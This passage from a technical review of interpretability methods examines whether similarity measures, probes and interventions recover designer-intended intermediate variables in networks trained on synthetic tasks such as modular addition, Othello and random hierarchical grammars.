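Even the c1 result is weaker than it looks. GW ignores which input is which, so it can detect only how many values a variable takes, how often it takes each one, and how far apart they are. Over the 3,481 pairs, c1, a and b all take each of their 59 values exactly 59 times. Using b as the target, coded in the same way, would therefore have given the same distances, apart from small differences due to sampling 1,000 of the pairs. The output of block 1 holds both c1 and b, and the GW distance cannot show which of them was matched.

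The other two variables differ in shape from c1, but only slightly. c2 takes 31 values, each 112 to 115 times, and c takes 17 values, each about 205 times. If any two different values of a variable are at distance 1, the GW objective between c1 and c2 themselves is between 0.015 and 0.02, about as large as the distances in the table. The table also gives only the smallest distance for each variable, so it doesn't show how much larger the distance was for the next-best layer.

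The result is still not trivial, because nothing in the method favoured the output of block 1 over the other representations, and it could easily have selected an attention head. The method found the layer whose cloud of inputs looks most like a variable with 59 equally common values, but the researchers needed their knowledge of the training procedure to identify that variable as c1.

### Probes on the same networks

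A probe does keep track of which input is which, so it can distinguish c1 from b. Gao and colleagues fitted linear probes for c1, c2 and c to all 93 representations and recorded the lowest error for each variable.

| Network and probe | c1 | c2 | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model L, linear | 0 (22 layers) | 0 (22 layers) | 0 (2 layers) |
| Model E, linear | 0.522 | 0.93 | 0 (6 layers) |
| Model E, two-layer | 0 (16 layers) | 0 (5 layers) | 0 (10 layers) |

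Model L's training guaranteed zero error at the outputs of blocks 1 and 2, because its temporary layers were themselves linear probes, as Gao and colleagues point out. The other 21 layers with zero error for c1 are more informative. Inside block 1, they include the hidden neurons of the feedforward layer after the non-linearity, but not before it. So c1 becomes linearly readable at position 28, near the end of the block. It remains readable in the keys, queries and values of block 2, which are weighted sums of that block's input.

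Gao and colleagues conclude that GW "can be a reliable alternative to the probes". On Model L, GW agreed with the probes about the outputs of blocks 1 and 2. However, the linear probe gave a long list of ties because c1 is available at all those places, so the ties aren't a defect. The probe also showed where c1 first becomes readable, which a single nearest layer cannot show.

On Model E, the linear probes failed for both intermediate variables. The best layer for c1 was in the second block and the best layer for c2 was in the first, the reverse of the order the designer intended. Gao and colleagues take this to suggest that Model E does not learn any function of c1 and c2.

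That is too strong for c1. They describe the scores both as residual errors from a regression and as percentages of wrong predictions. If 0.522 is the share of wrong predictions, the probe got 48% of the pairs right, compared with 1.7% for guessing one of 59 values. In that case, some layer in Model E contains a good deal of information correlated with c1, even if a weighted sum can't extract all of it. For c2, the probe got 7% right, which is only slightly better than the roughly 3% expected from guessing.

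They then tried a more powerful probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer and scikit-learn's default settings. It predicted all three variables perfectly. It could do this for c1 from any of 16 layers and for c2 from any of five, and both groups included the output of block 1.

### Did the two-layer probes find c1 and c2, or compute them?

Gao and colleagues argue that the probes found the intermediate values in the network rather than computing them. Probes on many layers in the third block predicted c1 with only 1% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. They reason that a probe able to compute c1 from any activations would have succeeded on those layers too.

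But a probe that computes c1 still needs a and b, or something equivalent, and many of the 93 representations don't contain both. For example, one head's attention pattern consists of a few weights that may barely depend on the input. The probe would fail on such a representation whether it normally reads c1 or computes it, so the uneven results show where the information needed to compute c1 is present at least as much as where c1 itself is.

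The same kind of probe recovers both c1 and c2 at the output of Model E's first block, and the result for c2 is a reason for suspicion. The block may compute both modular sums, or it may compute only one or neither, with the probe doing the rest. The probe has the capacity to memorise a good deal. Its hidden layer has 100 neurons by default, so a probe that reads the 128 numbers of the residual stream and chooses among 59 values has about 18,900 weights and biases, more than five for every possible input pair.

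Gao and colleagues report no control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed, with random labels in place of c1. It would also be easy to run the probe on the network's raw input encoding and on an untrained copy of Model E, neither of which contains any learned computation. If the probe still predicted c1 for pairs outside its training set, the probe itself would have to be computing c1.

The other check uses Model L, and only a synthetic task makes it possible. Gao and colleagues trained block 1 of Model L to output c1 and b, with no pressure to compute c2. A two-layer probe for c2 on that block's output would therefore measure how much of the second sum the probe can compute by itself. If the probe reached zero error, its success on Model E would be very weak evidence that Model E had already computed c2. Gao and colleagues report two-layer probes only for Model E.

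Neither check would establish that Model E uses c1. That would take interchange interventions, which the experiment did not include for any of the three networks.

### The heatmap has three groups, but they are not the three stages

The experiment's central claim is about cases where researchers have no particular variable to look for. Gao and colleagues computed the GW distance between every pair of Model L's representations. They saw three groups in the resulting heatmap and noted that they had also trained three functions into the network.

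Their approximate ranges can be compared with the table of positions. They group layers 20 to 44 with 52 to 72, and layers 12 to 19 with 45 to 51. The initial layers and the last few are "mainly similar to themselves".

| Positions | Alike with | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | themselves | input of block 1 and nearly all its keys, queries and values |
| 12–19 | 45–51 | attention scores and most attention patterns of block 1 |
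| 20–44 | 52–72 | block 1 from the head outputs to its output, then block 2 up to its keys, queries and values |
| 45–51 | 12–19 | attention scores and patterns of block 2 |
| 52–72 | 20–44 | block 2 from the head outputs to its output, then block 3 up to most of its keys, queries and values |
| 73–92 | themselves | the rest of block 3 |

There are six runs of consecutive layers but only three known stages, which cover positions 0 to 30, 31 to 61 and 62 to 92. The runs from 20 to 44 and from 52 to 72 each cross a boundary between stages.

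No measure, including GW, could have shown a jump at exactly 31 or 62, because the numbers on the two sides of each boundary are identical. The relevant changes occur inside the blocks, where a new variable appears. According to the linear probes, c1 became readable at position 28, so the group from 20 to 44 contains layers from before and after that change.

The grouping also puts position 30, the output of block 1, together with position 61, the output of block 2. These are the two positions where the designer knows what the network holds, which is c1 and b at position 30 and c2 and b at position 61. A heatmap that showed the designer's stages would have to separate them. GW could easily treat them as alike, because both are clouds of inputs arranged by b and by one other variable with many equally common values.

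The groups match the kind of component better. Attention scores and patterns in blocks 1 and 2 resemble each other, and most of what lies between them forms the other large group. Model 0 supports this reading. It does one sum and has no intermediate variable, yet Gao and colleagues found the first major difference in its heatmap at the attention scores (positions 13 to 16) and the second at the attention patterns (17 to 20). Model L has a group at almost the same positions, 12 to 19. Gao and colleagues interpret the differences in Model 0 as a sign that attention does most of the computation. A simpler explanation is that a table of attention shares differs in kind from a residual stream, so its distances will look different whatever the network computes.

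Differences in scale may add to this. Attention shares lie between 0 and 1, so the distances between them are bounded, while distances between activations in the residual stream or the feedforward layer are not. Gao and colleagues argue that GW grows steadily as distances are scaled up, so similar layers should stay closer together than dissimilar ones. That holds if the same factor multiplies the distances in every layer, but not if attention patterns and feedforward activations differ in scale. Dividing each layer's distances by their mean would show how much of the heatmap comes from scale.

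Architecture produces patterns in heatmaps of other networks too. Google's *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2021) shows a checkerboard in the CKA heatmap of an image network and traces it to skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next layers. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) describes large blocks, or long runs of highly similar layers, in wide and deep image networks trained on everyday photographs or medical images, with and without skip connections. Because blocks are common even where nobody designed any stages, counting three by eye when three were expected is weak evidence.

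The kind of component doesn't fully explain the heatmaps, however. In Model E, all representations from position 64 onwards resemble each other, including the attention scores and patterns of block 3. These would stand out if only the kind of component mattered. How a network was trained clearly affects its heatmap, and the difference between Models L and E is probably the best-supported finding from the two heatmaps.

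Gao and colleagues suggest that Model E learns most of the task in its early layers, leaving little for the later ones to do. Language models show a similar pattern. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) compares conventional training with a schedule that adds layers gradually, and reports that the grown models use their depth more efficiently, reaching their final performance only at the last layer. Model L resembles the grown models in that part of the task remained for each new block to learn when it was added.

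The later layers of Model E may still be doing something, even though their representations are similar by GW. A linear probe could read the final answer c without error at only six of the network's layers. So at 23 or more of the 29 similar positions from 64 to 92, c was not yet, or no longer, linearly readable without error, but the GW distance between these layers and the ones where it was readable is not large.

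The distances in Model E are also smaller overall than in Model L. Gao and colleagues attribute this to Model L having to learn c1 and c2. They mention that Model E may instead work with trigonometric functions of the inputs until late in the network. Larger activations in Model L would also produce this difference without a correction for scale.

The paper's later title, *Representation Similarity Reveals Implicit Layer Grouping in Neural Networks*, no longer includes the word "sub-networks". "Layer grouping" better describes what the heatmap of Model L contains.

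### Other measures on Model L

Gao and colleagues also drew heatmaps of Model L with five other measures. Augmented GW adds a term to the GW objective for matching neurons as well as inputs. The multi-scale intrinsic distance (MSID) takes less computation than GW, and they describe it as a lower bound on GW. The other three are RSA, CKA and the difference between distance tables (F above), which they call RSM.

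They report briefly that RSA and CKA showed groups at different levels, both within the attention layers and across blocks. Augmented GW was most sensitive to the attention computations. F picked out the last few layers within each block. They draw no separate conclusion about MSID on this network.

The result for F deserves more attention than it gets, because F's reported pattern comes closest to the ground truth of all the measures. The last few layers of a block are the feedforward layer and the block's output, and c1 becomes linearly readable there in block 1. F differs from GW mainly in keeping each input matched to itself, so GW's re-matching of inputs is probably why it does not show the end-of-block pattern.

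A less interesting explanation could be scale, though, since the feedforward hidden layer is four times as wide as the stream. Normalised versions of both heatmaps would help to decide between the two explanations, as would a numerical score. The designer knows which block each of the 93 representations belongs to and roughly where c1 becomes readable, so it would be simple to calculate how well the groups from each measure match this. Gao and colleagues compared the heatmaps by eye, which makes it easy to see three groups in whichever one is expected to have them.

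GW and CKA mostly agree within the residual stream of ordinary language models. Gahtan and colleagues ran a small check on the models in their study of effective depth, using the same 256 passages of text at every layer and dividing each layer's distances by their mean. Across pairs of layers, GW distance had a strong negative correlation with CKA similarity, and it grew with the number of layers between the two. The streams of real models therefore change shape with depth, unlike Gahtan and colleagues' idealised stream.

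## One task, several algorithms: when the network does not follow the designer's steps

Gao and colleagues could not establish whether Model E, their network trained end to end, ever forms c1 or c2. A simpler task shows that a network can be perfectly accurate and never form the designer's variables. Take a single sum,

c = (a + b) mod p

where p is a prime. The obvious program adds a and b, then subtracts p if the total is at least p. It has two intermediate variables, the ordinary sum and a yes-or-no value for whether the sum wrapped around. Researchers have taken apart many small networks trained on this task, and the best-understood ones use neither.

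### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-block transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. At first the network memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

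The trained network works with angles:

1. It turns each number a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k, called frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each frequency arranges the 113 numbers around a circle in a different order.
2. The attention heads and the feedforward layer combine the two inputs into the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b). If u stands for the angle w_k a and v for w_k b, the rules for adding angles are
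 cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v
 sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v
3. Each possible answer c receives a score, its *logit*, which is a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. The highest score wins.

Every cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, because a shift of 113 is a whole number of turns at every frequency. For a = 40 and b = 100, the sum is 140 and the answer is 27. Frequency 14 alone would barely separate 27 from 19 and 35. Those two answers are 8 away, and 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a multiple of 113, so they score 0.998. But frequency 35 gives them −0.99. With equal weights, the five frequencies together give 27 a score of 5, and 19 and 35 only 1.4 each.

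This computation has no wrap-around step. Inputs that sum to 27 and inputs that sum to 140 produce exactly the same sines and cosines in step 2, so a probe reading only those values could not tell the two cases apart. A probe reading a whole layer might still succeed by computing the wrap-around from leftover traces of a and b.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights and activations. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, approximate the map from feedforward neurons to logits with an error below 0.55%. Along each direction, the predicted function of a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activity.

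A periodic pattern could still be a by-product that the network doesn't use, so the most important evidence comes from ablations, which delete part of a computation and measure the effect. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the network's loss (its error measure), while deleting everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. Removing only the ten directions from the feedforward activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing.

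### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the *clock* and described a second, the *pizza*. Using p = 59, they compared an ordinary one-block transformer with one whose attention weights they fixed at a constant. The clock has to multiply the representations of a and b, but constant attention can only add them.

The pizza algorithm also starts with points on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. If E_a and E_b are the two points at one frequency w, then

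(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

A 12-hour clock face shows what this does. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and the midpoint between 8 and 10 lies towards 9, on the opposite side of the face. Both pairs sum to 6 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The network has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and the feedforward layer can easily compute absolute values. The resulting logit for answer c is

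|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is the algorithm's weakness. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish the sums 8 and 10. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not on another. The pizza network got 32.8% of pairs right when reduced to a single circle and 91.4% with three.

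Two measures based on these formulas help distinguish a pizza from a clock. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how closely the effect on a logit of a small change to a's representation matches the effect of the same change to b's. The effects are the same in a pizza, where a and b enter only through the sum of their representations, but generally differ in a clock, where they enter through products. *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among inputs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all inputs. It is low for a pizza because a − b sets the size of the first factor in its formula.

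| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Result of combining a and b | a point on the circle, at angle w(a + b) | the midpoint of two points on the circle |
| Non-linear operation needed | multiplication | absolute value |
| Gradient symmetricity in the example network | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance in the example network | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the pizza network's logits, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, and the clock formula explained 75%. Without an alternative to compare it with, the clock formula might have seemed reasonably well supported.

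*The Clock and the Pizza* then blends constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed a larger share for this change to occur. All these networks answered every validation pair correctly, so accuracy did not show which algorithm a network had learned.

### One algorithm or two?

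Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute how different the clock and the pizza are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they grouped feedforward neurons by frequency and looked at the shape that all the inputs form in each group just before the non-linearity. A clock should give a circle, where all input pairs with the same sum fall on one point, while a pizza should give a filled disc. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each kind, and found the same disc in both. In each case, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

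Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues support this with a theorem, which assumes that every neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b. The inputs then form a disc if the two waves have the same phase, and a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) if the phases are independent. Neither case can produce the clock's circle. A simple network that received a and b side by side formed a torus, while hundreds of transformers with both kinds of attention mostly formed discs. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

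That conclusion is a little too strong. The theorem excludes the clock by assuming that no neuron receives a product of waves, but the paper's appendix reports that some neurons in the ordinary transformers also received a term in a + b. The appendix also compares gradient symmetricity across architectures, using a standard distance between distributions. The distance was 0.78 between the two kinds of transformer and 1.35 between the most different pair of architectures. The two kinds of transformer therefore still differ considerably on this test, although neither of the old tests sorts every network correctly.

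Nanda and colleagues' measurements support the same conclusion. In an ideal pizza, the factor that depends on a − b would limit the variance explained by cos(w_k(a + b)) to about 81%, well below the 93% to 98% they measured. But they measured after the non-linearity and in a different network, so both results can be correct. Ordinary transformers may start from something close to a pizza and end up with something closer to a clock.

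McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of a more abstract algorithm that resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of candidates. In the modular addition example above, frequency 14 narrows it to 27 and numbers a few steps of 8 away, such as 19, 35, 11 and 43. Other frequencies give different candidates, and only the right answer fits them all. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks followed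 that pattern.

Networks that use the same algorithm can also differ in how many neurons carry it out. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer on addition modulo 31. With standard training, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 neurons. When they gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, it spread over about 254, and test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. The periodic computation was the same in both cases, so a researcher comparing lists of important neurons would find a large difference between networks that use the same algorithm.

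Whether the networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is. But the networks do not add two whole numbers and subtract p at any of these levels of detail.

Large language models can also depart from the expected steps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama answers questions about hours, months and weekdays with base-10 addition. One of Llama's neurons responds with a period of 10, so it fires for both 06:00 and 16:00. It behaves similarly for all three kinds of question, so a researcher looking there for remainders modulo 24, 12 or 7 would not find them.

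### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests can identify a single algorithm as the one a network uses. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One computes "a or b" and "a and b", then checks that the first is true and the second false. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", then checks whether either is true.

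They first searched for circuits by testing every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every assignment of logic gates to its neurons that matched the neurons' activations. There were 535.8 assignments per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

In the second search, the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate variables. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 distinct placements of these variables with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. Interchange interventions therefore supported two different accounts of how the same network works.

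When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. They found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

These counts are high partly because XOR has only four distinct inputs (apart from added noise), so many wrong explanations can pass by luck. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. That matters to someone who wants to locate a variable, but less to someone asking whether the network computes it at all.

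Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network swaps two minimal explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry ranks them equally.

Pretrained language models have the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions such as who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the correct answer is Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is often made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of those neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

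### When do two explanations agree?

Different circuits that pass the tests may describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models, all for the task of copying a token that had appeared earlier. They used common words to find some circuits and rare words to find others, and the circuits had different connections. However, connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and swapping activations between the two kinds of input showed that the representations were interchangeable.

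To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also built a synthetic task in which one cue signals that a small transformer should copy from the prompt and another signals that it should answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that six trained networks used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. This makes the negative result for common and rare words much more convincing.

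Different circuits are not always equivalent, though. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied several defensible analysis choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare two networks without first working out either algorithm. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They check whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, both outcomes should be about equally common, and the score, called *congruity*, is close to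 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

The researchers calibrated the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks running the same program, averaged 0.43 between networks running different sorting programs, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The score therefore reflects degrees of difference, which suits a case like the clock and pizza algorithms better than a yes-or-no answer would.

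Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models for completing a sentence with the right person's name. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. But the method still depends on knowing which components lie outside each circuit, so it is subject to some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found.

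### Othello: the right variable in another encoding

A network can also compute the designer's variable but store it in an unexpected form. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. The network received only the moves, but predicting legal ones requires information about the board. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty did poorly, while probes with a hidden layer did well. Changing the board state that these probes identified could change the moves the network predicted.

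*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that linear probes work if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the accuracy of such probes rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

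colour = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. Both m and t may be easy to read with weighted sums, but no weighted sum of the two gives their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute it. The new labels also suit the task better, since the legality of a move depends on whose discs are where, and the names of the colours make no difference.

The first linear probes therefore correctly showed that colour was not linearly encoded, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that the network had no representation of the board.

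### Orbits: good predictions without Newton

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) reports a different kind of negative result, on planetary motion. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on planets' trajectories, and it learned to predict them very accurately. A physicist would expect such a model to represent gravitational force, which determines the planets' motion under Newton's laws.

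Their *inductive bias probe* tests how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new information. If a model has organised what it knows around Newtonian mechanics, a few examples of forces should lead it to predict other forces correctly. This model's predictions did not follow Newton's law, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fit them, they got a nonsensical one. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that this failure persisted in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

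A network can predict orbits well without computing forces, by fitting the shape of a path and continuing it, just as Kepler described planetary orbits geometrically before Newton explained them. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, conclude that the mechanism was missing from the model, not merely hard to find there. That is the most natural reading, but the probe tests what a model readily learns next, which is only indirect evidence about the quantities it computes while predicting an orbit.

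### What interventions can settle

A method may fail to find the designer's variable because the network solves the task without computing it. Before researchers count the failure as the method's mistake, they need evidence other than task accuracy that the network computes the variable.

Interventions can often provide that evidence. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from each network, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. This result distinguishes the two algorithms more directly than the fit of a formula does. In Othello, simple vector arithmetic on the "mine" and "yours" directions controlled the network's moves, so the network uses the variable in that encoding. Designers can also avoid much of the uncertainty by constraining training so that a network must follow chosen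 steps.

The choice of intervention matters, however. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The model relied on a constant signal from the 12 selected neurons, which had nearly the same values for every question, so replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The zeroing result alone would have looked like good evidence that these neurons held information about the capital in question.

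Interventions also rest on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists several, including that the chosen components account for every causal path and that replacing activations does not switch on a dormant path. If the search for a variable's location may use any map, even perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is weak evidence that the network uses that variable.

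Researchers must propose a hypothesis before an intervention can test it. Only 34% of the one-block transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy represented the numbers as clean circles. Others arranged them along a line or a twisted three-dimensional curve, and the team left detailed analysis of those networks for later.

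## Random grammars: data with a known hierarchy of features

Networks trained on modular addition can skip the designer's intermediate variables because other ways to compute the answer are just as easy to learn. In a second family of synthetic tasks, a network needs far more training data to learn the shortcuts. A network that classifies new inputs correctly after relatively few training examples has therefore very probably grouped its inputs the way the designer did.

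*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) introduced these tasks as the *Random Hierarchy Model*, a kind of small artificial grammar. Each class label expands into a short string of symbols, each of which expands into a string of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the bottom string and has to output the label.

There are n_c labels, and each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. Every label and symbol has m alternative expansions, each s symbols long. The alternatives are *synonyms*, since swapping one for another never changes the label. The designer draws the rules at random and keeps them fixed. No two symbols at the same level share an expansion, so every valid string has exactly one label.

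### One input traced up its tree

A tiny instance has two labels and two levels, with three symbols at each level, expansions of length two, and two synonyms for each label or symbol.

| Label or symbol | Expansions |
|---|---|
| Label 1 | AB or CA |
| Label 2 | BB or AC |
| A | xy or zz |
| B | yx or xz |
| C | yy or zx |

In the input zzyx, the pair zz can only come from A, and yx only from B. The pair AB can only come from label 1, so the answer is 1. The two capital letters are the intermediate variables. There are 16 valid inputs, eight for each label.

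Replacing zz with its level-1 synonym xy turns zzyx into xyyx, which still stands for AB. Replacing AB with its level-2 synonym CA could give yyzz, which differs from zzyx at all four positions but still has the label 1.

### Measuring whether a layer ignores synonyms

Cagnetta and colleagues' *synonymic sensitivity* compares two kinds of change to the input:

S_{k,l} = average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖² / average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²

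Here f_k(x) is the representation of input x at layer k, x′ is x with every level-l group replaced by a random synonym, and y is an unrelated input.

The value is near 1 when swapping synonyms changes the layer's output as much as switching to an unrelated input does, and near 0 when swapping synonyms barely changes the output but switching to an unrelated input still does.

This directly tests whether a representation drops irrelevant detail, one of the three criteria for a learned abstraction. A low value doesn't show which variable the layer holds, because a layer that stored only the label would also ignore level-1 synonyms. Sensitivity to higher-level swaps identifies the variable. For example, a layer that holds A and B but has not yet combined them ignores level-1 swaps and responds to level-2 swaps. If the network has no skip connections, later layers receive only that layer's output,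 so a correct answer must come from the information that remains in it.

### Three levels learned from 4,096 examples

The main demonstration uses n_c = m = v = 8, with three levels and expansions of length two, so each input is a string of eight symbols. The eight symbols at each level have eight expansions each, which together cover all 64 possible pairs, so all 8^8 (about 16.8 million) strings are valid.

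Cagnetta and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter to successive patches of its input. The first layer processed the string as four separate pairs, the second combined those into two groups, the third covered the whole string, and the fourth produced the label scores. After training on enough examples, the network ignored differences between level-1 synonyms from layer 2 onwards, level-2 synonyms from layer 3, and level-3 synonyms at layer 4. The layer-4 result shows little more than that the network classified correctly, because layer 4 is the output.

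Each invariance appears one layer later than one might expect because a single weighted sum generally can't produce it. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives a small example in which αβ, αα and βα are synonyms but ββ is not. A weighted sum that has the same value for the first three must also have that value for ββ. In the larger grammar, a neuron whose response didn't change when any level-1 synonyms were swapped would have to satisfy 56 such conditions with 16 weights.

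As the training set grew, the sensitivities to all three levels fell together, and the test error fell with them. The transition came at around

P* = n_c m^L = 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples

or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. The same formula predicted the amount of data needed for grammars with other numbers of labels, levels and synonyms.

### Where the number comes from

Counting alone can reveal synonyms. In the tiny grammar, the 16 inputs divide as follows according to their first pair.

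| First pair | Hidden letter | Inputs with label 1 | Inputs with label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | A | 2 | 2 |
| zz | A | 2 | 2 |
| yx | B | 0 | 2 |
| xz | B | 0 | 2 |
| yy | C | 2 | 0 |
| zx | C | 2 | 0 |

Synonyms have identical counts, so a learner can group the pairs from only the inputs and labels, without being given the letters. But with a small training set, sampling noise hides the match between synonyms' counts.

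In the larger grammar, three successive choices among eight expansions lead from a label to the first pair. That makes 512 routes to 64 possible pairs, or eight routes per pair on average. Because the rules are random, the number of routes varies by about √8, or 35% of the average, and this variation is the signal.

A training set of P examples contains each combination of label and first pair about P/512 times, with a relative sampling error of 1/√(P/512). Signal and noise are equal when P/512 = 8, which gives P = 4,096. In general, the condition is

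m^L / (mv) = P / (n_c mv)

and mv cancels, leaving n_c m^L. This short version treats the routes as independent, but Cagnetta and colleagues reach the same result without that assumption when m and n_c are large.

They also show how gradient descent can use the counts. In a simplified network that reads only the first pair, the first update to a pair's weights depends on how often the pair occurs with each label. Synonyms therefore receive nearly equal updates once the counts are reliable. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) extends the argument to deep convolutional networks and proves that, from inputs and labels alone, each layer can learn usable stand-ins for the rules at its level.

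The counting argument probably also explains why all levels appear together. Once a network has grouped the level-1 synonyms, the remaining task is a grammar with one fewer level, which needs only 8 × 8² = 512 examples, an eighth of what the network already has.

### When networks fail to learn the hierarchy

If networks learn from these counts, they should fail when the counts are unrelated to the label. Cagnetta and colleagues built grammars in which every pair, at every position and level, was equally common under all labels. The simplest case is parity, where the label depends on whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and no part of the string predicts the label on its own. Convolutional networks with the right shape stayed close to random guessing, in most cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

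Learning also failed in the "lazy" regime, where a very wide network fits its training data while its hidden representations barely change. Lazy networks with the same tree-shaped filters made errors even when the training set included nearly every input. Shallow networks needed to train on a fixed share of all possible inputs, and the number of inputs in that share grows exponentially with the length of the string.

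### How much the architecture builds in

The convolutional network's filters match the tree exactly, since each one covers symbols with a common parent. This largely determines the earliest layer at which each invariance can appear. Level-1 invariance could have emerged at layer 2, 3 or 4, level-2 invariance at layer 3 or 4, and level-3 invariance only at layer 4. Each one emerged at the earliest layer available, which is informative, but much less so than finding three stages in a network where they could have emerged at any layer.

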